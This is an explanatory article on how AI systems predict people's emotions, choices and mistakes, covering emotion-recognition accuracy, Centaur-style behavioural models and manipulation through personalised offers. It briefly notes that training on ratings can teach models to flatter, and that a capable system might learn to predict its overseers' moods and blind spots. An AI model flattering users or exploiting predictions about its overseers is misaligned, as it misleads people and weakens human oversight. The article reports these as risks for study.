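# AI that predicts human emotions, actions and mistakes: how it works and why it raises safety concerns

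## What does it mean for an AI system to predict a person?

Some AI systems estimate what a person feels, what they will do next, or where they are likely to go wrong. Companies build many of these systems on purpose, for call centres, advertising, cars and teaching software. General chatbots have acquired some of the same ability as a by-product of their training. This ability raises safety concerns because anyone who can forecast a person's reactions can pick the words, price or moment that brings about the reaction they want. How well AI systems can do this is less clear, and depends a good deal on what they predict and about whom.

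A phone company might use a software sales assistant that listens to calls and advises staff. A customer phones to cancel her contract. From her words and voice, the software estimates that she is annoyed but not yet angry. It estimates a 30% chance that she will stay if the company offers a discount, and a 45% chance if it offers a television package that is free for three months and then costs €15 a month. From the records of earlier customers, it also estimates that she will probably forget to cancel the package when the free months end, even though she intends to.

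The customer in this example is imaginary, but companies already sell or test much of what it describes. destinationCRM's *Clari + Salesloft Launches Salesloft Conversation Intelligence* describes a product that can suggest a next step to the seller when a buyer's sentiment shifts. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 sales calls by a European telecommunications firm and found that a language model could predict quite accurately, after one minute, that a call would end without a sale.

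### Emotions, actions and mistakes

Nobody can directly observe an emotion such as the customer's annoyance. Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from face, voice, body signals or words, and the inference can be checked only against what the person reports or what another observer thinks. The signals can mislead. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 staff at a Chinese power company's call centre, where an assistant tagged callers' emotions. One complained that the assistant relied on loudness and often mistook a normal speaking volume for a bad attitude, and most of the staff ignored the tags. The study was small, covered one workplace and did not log how often the tags were wrong. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) distinguishes detecting an emotion that a customer has already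 expressed from anticipating how each possible reply will change the customer's next emotional state. An agent deciding what to say is helped only by the second, because detection does not show what effect a reply will have.

A behavioural model predicts actions, such as whether she cancels. It takes a person's situation and history and gives a probability for each thing the person might do next. Anyone can compare these forecasts with what people went on to do.

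A mistake is a choice that is worse than an alternative, judged by the person's own goal or by an agreed standard such as the best chess move. To predict one, a system must forecast what the person will do and also judge what would be better, and that judgment is often contentious. Keeping a television package at €15 a month is a mistake if the customer never wanted it, but not if she has grown to like it. Manzoor and colleagues had an easier standard, the firm's profit, and found errors made by the salespeople. The salespeople tended to wait for customers to say "I'm not interested", which customers rarely say early in a call. Near the end of a shift, they cut calls short regardless of the chance of a sale, when a better judge of the odds would have cut mainly the hopeless ones.

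Research on predicting emotions and research on predicting actions developed largely separately. Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) named the first field and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", so the field included influencing emotions from the start. MIT Technology Review's review of the book, *Thinking About Emotional Machines* (1998), accepted that computers could reason about feelings but treated computers with emotional intelligence of their own as science fiction. Action prediction developed more through commerce. In the 2000s, search engines and social networks trained models on enormous logs of clicks to estimate how likely a user was to click on a given advertisement. Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, combined the two kinds of prediction because human writing contains both people's feelings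 and their decisions.

### A population, a kind of person, one individual

Suppose 30% of customers accept a certain offer. Software that gives every customer a 30% chance of accepting is exactly right about the population but doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Dividing customers by age or payment record produces forecasts for groups of similar people. Forecasting what an individual will do is much harder, because it requires distinguishing between customers whose records look the same.

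Language models can reproduce the behaviour of a group more closely than that of its individual members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier study in which hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network, but replaces the people with language models. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and leaves the cooperator nothing, and two defectors earn nothing. The simulated group behaved much like the human one, with cooperation falling early and then settling, but the individual players matched less well. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the models cooperated in 29%, with a standard deviation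 of 7. The simulated players were therefore far too alike on the grid, although their spread was close to the human one on a second, irregular network. The researchers had also chosen this model from nine because its average was closest to the human data, which explains some of the agreement at group level.

A digital twin is a language model that is given data about one real person and has to answer or act as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* reports that even supplying a person's full record improved accuracy about that person only marginally, and attributes much of the sameness in the twins' answers to the underlying model. *Mind the Gaps (2026)* also describes twins shifting towards the population average when they face unfamiliar material.

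This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that a chatbot has figured them out personally, but less so when companies use prediction to sell things. A company that makes a million calls profits from a small shift in the odds across a type of customer, without having to predict any individual correctly.

### Predicting without understanding

A system can predict a choice without containing any account of why people make it. The best-known example, Centaur, is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts those choices better than most models that psychologists had built for the purpose. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* argues that predicting choices in this way is not yet science. Centaur can produce response times, for instance, but they don't show how long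 the model spent thinking. The paper argues that a theory should also explain, raise new questions and guide interventions.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and largely concede the point, writing that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They also tested a harsher criticism, that the models merely extend the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using the task. When they blanked out the content of what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance, so the models do use the task. But they lack a mechanism, and this shows on experiments unlike the training data, where only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the extra training.

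The lack of an explanation limits some harmful uses of prediction but not others. The phone company can profit from customers forgetting to cancel without knowing why they forget. To influence a particular customer, though, it needs to know how that customer will respond to different things the agent might say, and records of what people did when nobody was trying to influence them are a poor guide to that.

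### How systems acquire the ability

One way to predict people is to build a model specifically for that task. Engineers collect examples with the answer attached, such as photographs of faces labeled with emotions or records of people's choices like the Psych-101 dataset, and adjust the model until its outputs match the answers. The model learns to predict the labels, so if they are other people's impressions of a face, it learns to predict those impressions.

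Language models take the other route, which requires no labeling. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates the argument with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both. Each article has one unnamed writer. A model trained to predict the next statement in an article will do better if it works out which type of writer produced it, because the opening statements give clues to the writer's beliefs and those beliefs determine what comes next. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and examined its internal state partway through an article. A simple readout identified the type of writer with 98% accuracy. Setting the internal state by hand to the average for the first type made the network produce that type's statements 89% of the time.

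Real text works similarly, though less neatly. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Andreas claims only that larger models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions.

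Later work found much richer structure. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) located patterns of activity corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. As the dose of a painkiller mentioned in a user's message increased, with the rest of the wording almost unchanged, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" weaker. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an explanation close to Andreas's, using customer service as an example. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a system that predicts messages does better with some grasp of anger. These findings don't imply that the model feels anything. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion matters to the text at that point,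 including that of the assistant character the model is playing, so they aren't a lasting record of the user.

Training a model to predict text produces a system that continues documents. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical score and high-scoring outputs become more likely. In training on human feedback, the score comes from people who rate the answers or, because people are slow and expensive, from a second model that imitates their ratings. The system therefore learns to produce favourable reactions in people. Accurate, clear answers usually get the best ratings, but sometimes flattering ones do, so the rater's weakness for flattery can shape the system even if nobody has built a model of the rater. This further training also seems to make models worse at imitating people. Oh and Gobet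 started from models that had not gone through it, citing evidence from Binz and colleagues that it reduces the match with human behaviour.

### From a signal to an effect

A prediction can harm a person only through a chain of four steps: a signal from the person, a model that turns the signal into an estimate, an action chosen using that estimate, and an effect on the person. Manzoor and colleagues' system for sales calls has all four. The signal is the transcript of the call so far. At set moments, the system either waits or ends the call. The firm sets the value of each choice based on the cost of the salesperson's time and the profit from a sale. The best rule is to quit as soon as quitting is worth more than the expected value of waiting. The researchers used past calls to work out when quitting would have been the better choice, then trained a GPT-4.1 model to reproduce those decisions.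 On calls it had not seen, the model would have kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total time on the phone by 36%.

That output is only "wait" or "quit" and contains no estimate of the customer. The system's model of the person is implicit in the decision, so an inspector looking for a customer profile would not find one.

Any of these steps can fail. The caller may just have a loud voice, or the estimate may be right and the caller may still refuse. A system can also influence someone without a model of them, by using a message that works on nearly everyone. Evidence that AI systems predict people and can influence them therefore does not establish that they influence people because of the prediction. To establish that, an experimenter has to run the same system with and without its information about the person and compare the results.

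Whether a prediction helps the person also depends largely on whose objective the system serves. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, point out that an algorithm able to predict what people will buy, and at what price, could tell someone with diabetes about a health product that suits them. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill, a law professor, also defends some personal pricing, since adjusting a price to a buyer's taste or means lets more people buy. But he objects to charging a buyer more only because of a stronger cognitive bias. Harvard Law School's *Algorithmic Harm*, which presents a book by Bar-Gill and Sunstein, gives the general rule that well-informed consumers without such biases will probably gain from algorithms, while consumers who lack information or focus too much on the short term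 can lose badly. In the phone call, the estimate that the customer will forget to cancel could prompt a reminder in the third month, or it could be the reason for offering her the package.

The same kinds of prediction can help people. Mediamatic's *Affective Computing* (1997) quotes Picard's observation that a good teacher notices a student's feelings and responds to them, perhaps by leaving a hint for the student to discover. Tutoring software can do something similar by estimating a student's frustration and predicting their next mistake. Cars can monitor a driver's eyes and steering for signs of drowsiness and sound a warning before the driver drifts out of the lane. A helpline can use a model to pick out messages that suggest a crisis, so that a counsellor reads those first. In each case the operator and the person want roughly the same thing, but that can change even if the model doesn't,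 for instance if an insurer buys the drowsiness records.

### Persuasion, manipulation and oversight

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing someone's mind or conduct with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around their judgement by deceiving them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also count exploiting cognitive biases as manipulation. This wider definition is more useful here because a manipulator can use a forecast of someone's weak points without lying. (The study uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour, and "rational persuasion" for the kind that relies on reasons.) An agent who tells the customer that the package will cost €15 a month from the fourth month is persuading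 her, while one who mentions the price only in passing, because the software has found that customers like her miss it, is manipulating her.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Trying to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert their reasoning. The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation works and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. Personalisation, which means fitting a message or offer to what is known about an individual, can be used for either persuasion or manipulation.

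*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Overseers include a senior radiologist who corrects a faulty AI report on a scan in real time and a developer who notices over a longer period that accuracy is slipping and retrains the model. Both need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. Overseers also have moods, habits and blind spots, which a capable enough system might learn to predict just as it might a customer's.

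## How well can AI read emotions?

Software that responds to a person's mood first has to estimate it from something it can record, such as the person's face, voice, heart rate or messages. In published tests, AI scores high on written descriptions of emotional situations and much lower on faces and voices. Psychologists also disagree about whether faces show enough to judge a person's mood.

### From a recording to a label

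The older kind of emotion recogniser is a model trained on labelled recordings, such as photographs of faces. Engineers can ask actors to look angry and label the photographs accordingly, or they can pay observers to pick a word from a list for each photograph. The list is usually close to the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman made standard: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The trained model, called a classifier, gives every label on the list a score. For a new face it might return 0.7 for anger, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for disgust, and the product displays "angry". Software that uses the pitch, loudness and rhythm of a voice works the same way, as does software that uses heart rate or sweat.

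Some face-reading software detects facial movements before interpreting them as emotions. It uses a coding system that Ekman and Wallace Friesen devised, which numbers the visible movements of a face (4 is a lowered brow, 12 a raised lip corner). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and feelings, reports that such software agrees with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. When 38 algorithms competed on everyday photographs in 2017, accuracy fell below 83%.

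Detecting a lowered brow, even perfectly, doesn't establish that the person is angry. Benchmark labels don't settle the question, because they record what observers thought or what actors intended, and a face reader's score measures only how often it agrees with those labels. Body sensors don't solve the problem either. Barrett and colleagues point out that the electrical conductance of people's skin can rise, fall or stay the same when they are angry, and that no measure of the body or brain yet reliably identifies any one emotion.

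### Answers in free wording

A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures, sound or video as well as text, doesn't need a list of emotions to choose from. The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an encoder turns the picture or sound into lists of numbers, which an adapter converts into the form that the model uses for words. The model then generates its answer one piece of text at a time, each time choosing the most likely continuation given the picture or sound, the question and the answer so far. The answer can be "angry" or something more detailed, such as "relieved, and a bit embarrassed about it", with reasons. The survey also notes that general-purpose models do worse on emotions than on other tasks involving images and sound unless developers train them specially.

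*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on video clips with open-ended descriptions of emotions. In the best setup, one model wrote notes on the speaker's tone and pitch, another wrote notes on expressions and gestures, and a third listed the emotions using both sets of notes and the subtitles. Combining sound, video and text worked better than using only one or two of them, and video contributed most. The test set had only about 330 clips.

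Some of these models seem to share internal units between recognizing an angry face and recognizing an angry voice. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, searched three open models for the units that respond most selectively to each emotion. In one of them, Gemma 4, they switched off the 0.5% of units most tied to a given emotion in faces. Recognition of that emotion fell from about 60% to 35% on average, while recognition of the others rose slightly. Units found using faces also affected the recognition of emotion in voices, and vice versa. This fits with the emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues located in Claude, but a model can have an internal pattern for anger and still apply it to the wrong person.

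### Scores on faces and voices

In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 20 models label 11,072 photographs from four standard datasets, choosing from a list of seven or eight emotions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the datasets' labels 62% of the time, while random guessing would score about 13%. Most of the models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time and almost never recognised contempt. GPT-5 scored only 23%, largely because it answered "neutral" whenever a photograph was blurry. Several models scored above 70% on the two easier datasets, but the best score on the two harder ones was only about 50%.

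Emotions are harder for AI to read from voices than from faces. Zhao and colleagues' three models chose among five emotions, so guessing would score 20%. The models scored 49% to 64% on faces, but only 27% to 37% on speech from podcasts.

One reason is that the models rely on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 7,939 multiple-choice questions to separate what a speaker says from how they say it. In some clips, an actor speaks a neutral sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice. In others, the words and voice agree, or they conflict, as in sarcasm, or there are no words. The table shows the best score any model reached with the recording (and the transcript, where there was one), next to the score for always choosing the most common emotion in the set.

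| What the clip contains | Best model | Always naming the commonest emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 43.1% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words | 22.7% | 32.6% |

On sarcasm, the best model barely beat a rule that ignores the recording, and on wordless sounds every model did worse than that rule. A call-centre worker in Qin and colleagues' study complained of the opposite fault, an assistant that relied on loudness.

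Newer models have replaced those that Chen and colleagues tested, but the weakness still appears in this year's research. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) includes a clip of a soldier recording a loving message to his parents before a suicide mission, his voice shaking with fear. Most of the speech models in the study did well on three standard datasets, but mainstream methods lost accuracy when tone and words conflicted in this way.

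Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how conflict between a speaker's words and voice affects AI accuracy in ordinary recordings. They rated the words and the voice in each clip on the same three scales (how pleasant, how intense, how dominant) and measured conflict as the distance between the two ratings. For an OpenAI audio model, each standard step up in conflict raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%, depending on the collection of recordings, after adjusting for the emotion and the length of the clip. Models from two other companies showed no such consistent effect, though one was already so inaccurate that conflict could hardly have made it worse.

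In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on the material. OpenAI's model identified the emotion in 81% of sentences written to express a particular emotion when it had only the transcript, and in 91% when it also had the sound. On lines from the television series *Friends*, its accuracy was 61% with the transcript alone and 54% with the sound added. Simple classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the three-scale ratings did better on conflicting clips than on the rest, which suggests that the information is available but the language models combine it badly.

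### Tests written for people

Language models do much better when someone describes the situation in writing. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure people's understanding of emotions. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In other items, the test-taker chooses the best way to calm a colleague or to handle their own irritation. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

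The full question lists of three of the tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers. That can't fully explain their scores, because they also averaged 86% on a test whose publisher keeps the questions under copyright. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. People found these as difficult as the originals, and judged 88% of the new scenarios not to be close copies of old ones.

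The human comparison groups were mostly students, university staff and online workers. Experts or psychological theory determined the right answers, so 81% means agreement with an expert view of what people typically feel. More importantly, the tests supply facts that are missing in a real encounter. The question about Alfonso states that the supervisor was unpleasant and has gone, but a camera pointed at Alfonso's face would record neither fact.

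### Does a scowl mean anger?

Many commercial products depend on what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression from which others can read it. This works only if the expression is reliable, meaning that people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise. Both must hold across cultures.

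The evidence that people reliably show the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any emotion. Most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so its specificity is largely unknown. In one study, 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the smile with wrinkled eyes that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. People in different cultures can also interpret the same face differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face commonly associated with fear as a sign of threat.

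A system that relies on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry, for example while concentrating. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls.

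Researchers disagree about whether emotions reliably occur with the facial expressions predicted for them. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its complete predicted expression, or 0.23 with partial expressions included, and concluded that the two do not reliably go together. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that the same data show an association up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Both can be true because typical effects in social psychology are small, so a link can be large by that standard and still be far too weak to tell an employer what one applicant feels.

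The mistakes AI makes about faces can also vary with a person's race and sex. Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion readers. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, Face++ rated Black players as angry twice as often as white players, and Microsoft's software rated them as contemptuous three times as often when the expression was ambiguous. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* adds that this sometimes happened even when the player was smiling. Rhue attributes the result to bias in the labelled training pictures, which a classifier would copy. In a separate study of photographs of members of Congress, researchers judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling, but Google's software applied the label "smile" to fewer than 25% of the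 men and more than 90% of the women.

Defenders of the technology reply that nobody has to rely on the face alone. Context does help people. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, observers saw photographs of actors playing detailed scenes, with and without a description of the scene, and the description changed which emotions they saw. Scientific American prints a cropped photograph from 1964 of a woman who looks distraught; the full picture shows a happy crowd of Beatles fans. Han and colleagues' result, that sound, video and text work best together, also supports using more than the face.

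This is a good reply, and Barrett and colleagues would accept much of it, since they argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends on its context. But it relies on the system combining its evidence well, and the tests with conflicting words and voices show that current models often do this badly. It also doesn't help a product that only has a camera. For a phone company, the caller's own words are probably the best evidence, although a system that reads only the transcript will misread a sarcastic "that's just wonderful".

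### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a call centre buys a detector that is right about 80% of angry callers and 80% of calm ones, and that 10% of callers are angry. Of every 1,000 callers, 100 are angry, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the 900 calm callers, which is 180 people. So 260 callers set off the alarm and only 80 of them are angry:

P(angry | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

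Only 31% of the detector's alarms are right, even though it works as advertised, because calm callers outnumber angry ones nine to one and a modest error rate among them produces more alarms than the angry callers do. If half of all callers were angry, 80% of the alarms would be right. With 10% angry, 64% would be right if the detector wrongly flagged only 5% of calm callers. If it wrongly flagged 40% of the calm callers from one ethnic group, a bias of the kind Rhue found, only 18% of its alarms about that group would be right.

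Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. If each alarm makes a supervisor listen in for a minute, the 180 false alarms waste some time. If each alarm goes on the record of the employee who took the call, most of the entries are undeserved. Missed callers are a much smaller problem in this example, because only 20 of the 740 callers who set off no alarm are angry.

The same detector is more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals. If the share of angry callers doubled to 20% after a price increase, the share of flagged calls would rise from 26% to 32%, which a manager with thousands of calls would notice. Barrett writes in Scientific American that software that pools many people's reactions will be more accurate than software that assesses one person. Pooling cancels random errors but not bias, so averaging over more photographs would not have corrected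 Google's count of smiling men.

### Emotion software at work

Employers still use these systems on individuals. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* lists several cases. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents. Burger King is testing a headset chatbot, Patty, that rates how friendly employees are to customers. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. The app MorphCast analyses faces in video meetings. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* notes that employers may not have to tell staff about these tools, though the EU bans most emotion recognition at work.

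In a call centre, the software can estimate the caller's mood and prompt the agent to apologise or slow down, as the assistant in Qin and colleagues' study did, or it can score the agent on qualities such as friendliness. Both uses have the same accuracy problem, but an agent who can hear the caller can overrule a bad prompt. An agent with a low score may not know how the system calculated it or be able to dispute it.

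Hiring is another use. Scientific American describes how Airtame, a company with about 100 employees, had applicants record 60-second answers to two or three questions. Software from Retorio analysed their faces, voices and words, gave each a personality profile and ranked them for the recruiter. An Airtame manager believed the software worked and had a chart in which several recent sales hires with better scores also performed better. This is very thin evidence, because it covers a handful of people and leaves out the applicants who scored badly and were not hired.

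### Wrong readings and right ones

Wrong readings do harm when someone acts on them. A job applicant might fail an interview for looking nervous while thinking, or a customer service agent might get a poor review for having a flat voice. Better training data, more context, human checks and a ban on using the output against individuals can reduce this harm.

Accurate readings can harm people too, and improving the software makes this worse. Ellen Cushing, writing in The Atlantic, worries more about software that works than about software that fails. On top of their own jobs, workers would have to do "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". They would also lose the freedom to be privately miserable at work. Ekman, whose research much of the industry relies on, now regards emotion recognition as a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated.

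Correctly reading a customer's emotions gives a company an advantage that the customer can't see. A customer who phones to cancel her contract may be annoyed but too polite to say so. A system that detects this could signal to the agent that there is time for one more offer before she hangs up.

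## How well can AI forecast what people will do?

An agent who knows that a caller is annoyed still doesn't know whether she will accept one more offer. Behavioural models try to forecast that. The best current models forecast the average behaviour of large groups quite well but are much weaker on individuals. Some impressive figures for individuals mostly reflect how similar people's answers are.

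### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a participant in an experiment chooses between getting 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of getting 4 points, with nothing otherwise. A model predicts a 70% chance that she takes the sure 3 points. If she does, the forecast was good, though a forecast of 90% would have been better.

To capture this, researchers look up the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made, and penalise the model by the negative of its natural logarithm. The model's score is the average penalty over all N choices, called the negative log-likelihood:

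score = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better. The model above scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if she takes the sure points and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if she gambles. A model that always assigns 50% to each option scores 0.69 whatever she chooses, so a model must score below 0.69 on two-way choices to be useful.

The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. A model that gives 99% to the sure points gets a penalty of 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong. If 70% of people take the sure points, that model averages 1.39 per person, twice the penalty of a 50% forecast. A forecast of 70% averages 0.61, the lowest possible, so training a model to reduce this penalty moves its forecasts toward the real odds. Training goes through recorded choices and adjusts the model slightly each time to give the person's actual choice a higher probability.

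A forecast can receive an infinite penalty if it gives zero probability to something that then happens. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models on 24 classic psychology tasks, and one model, Laya, received this penalty. Its software rounded probabilities to four decimal places, so 192 of the 108,248 human answers in one task had a forecast probability of exactly zero, making Laya's score for the whole task infinite.

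### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers wrote out the sessions in the Psych-101 collection as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training penalised the model only for errors in predicting participants' choices, so it learned to predict what people would do rather than the wording of the instructions.

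The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the other 10% and on experiments that differed from the training data. The table shows the average penalty for Centaur, for Llama without the extra training, and for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
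| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with a new number of machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because some tasks offer more options than others. In the first row, Centaur's penalty of 0.44 means it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. The gain is moderate but consistent, as Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

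Centaur is limited as a forecaster of people in general because the participants in its training data, Psych-101, came mostly from educated, Western populations. The dataset also contains little about each participant, such as age or personality, so Centaur can tell people apart mainly by the choices they made earlier in the same session.

Oh and Gobet found that a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants if training could adjust enough extra parameters. In one set-up, training on human choices cut the penalty of a model of this size from 0.73 to 0.53, and using a model 23 times larger cut it by only another 0.02. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. The models seem to be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from these records, since people are partly inconsistent.

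Model size still mattered on 18 experiments absent from the training data, where the penalties of eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. On familiar experiments, the same models' penalties were nearly equal, at 0.51 to 0.54. A company with plenty of records of one kind of decision can therefore probably forecast it with a small, cheap model, but it shouldn't expect that model to forecast a new kind well.

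### Is a good forecast a theory?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, but many cognitive scientists disagree. *Not Even Wrong* argues that a theory has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model trained like Centaur could reproduce that pattern if the data contained it. The paper also questions the comparison with people, because many participants saw images or had to respond under time pressure, while Centaur received written descriptions that its developers had not tested on people.

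In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a machine works the way a person does because it produces the same output. They looked at a task in which participants choose between two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second choice, and learn from the rewards that follow. Language models without Centaur's training, given only information about how the task works, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. This is only one task, so the result doesn't undermine Centaur's record on the others, but it shows that a good fit to human choices is weak evidence about how a model works internally.

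An AI that predicts what people will do without explaining why can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used a language model to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In all of them, the participant had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations produced a model that fitted as well as Centaur and that a person can understand.

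As its critics say, Centaur is not itself a theory. For someone who only wants to know what customers will choose, this matters mainly when circumstances change, because a theory would give more reason to expect the forecasts to hold than a record of past accuracy does.

### Playing well and predicting players

Hou's results show that a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at predicting people who attempt it. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by a hidden rule, hear only whether each answer was right, and have to notice when the rule changes. Nox, a model built to choose quickly from a fixed list of options, got 32% of its cards right when it played by itself, the best of the seven open models (guessing scores 25%). But its forecasts of what people would do had an average penalty of 1.55, worse than the 1.39 for treating all options as equally likely.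 Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, got only 28% of its cards right but predicted people best of the seven, with a penalty of 1.34.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the experimenter turns a model's probabilities into a move. When every model played its most probable option, Minitaur was also the best player, at 34%. In a slot-machine task, Nox was the best open model at both playing and predicting. A model can therefore do well at both, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

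A new language model that solves harder problems than the last one isn't necessarily better at predicting its users. This is probably because forecasting people includes forecasting their slips, habits and hesitations, and a stronger system has fewer of these. For example, a chess engine that always finds the best move is a poor guide to what a beginner will play.

### Copies of real people

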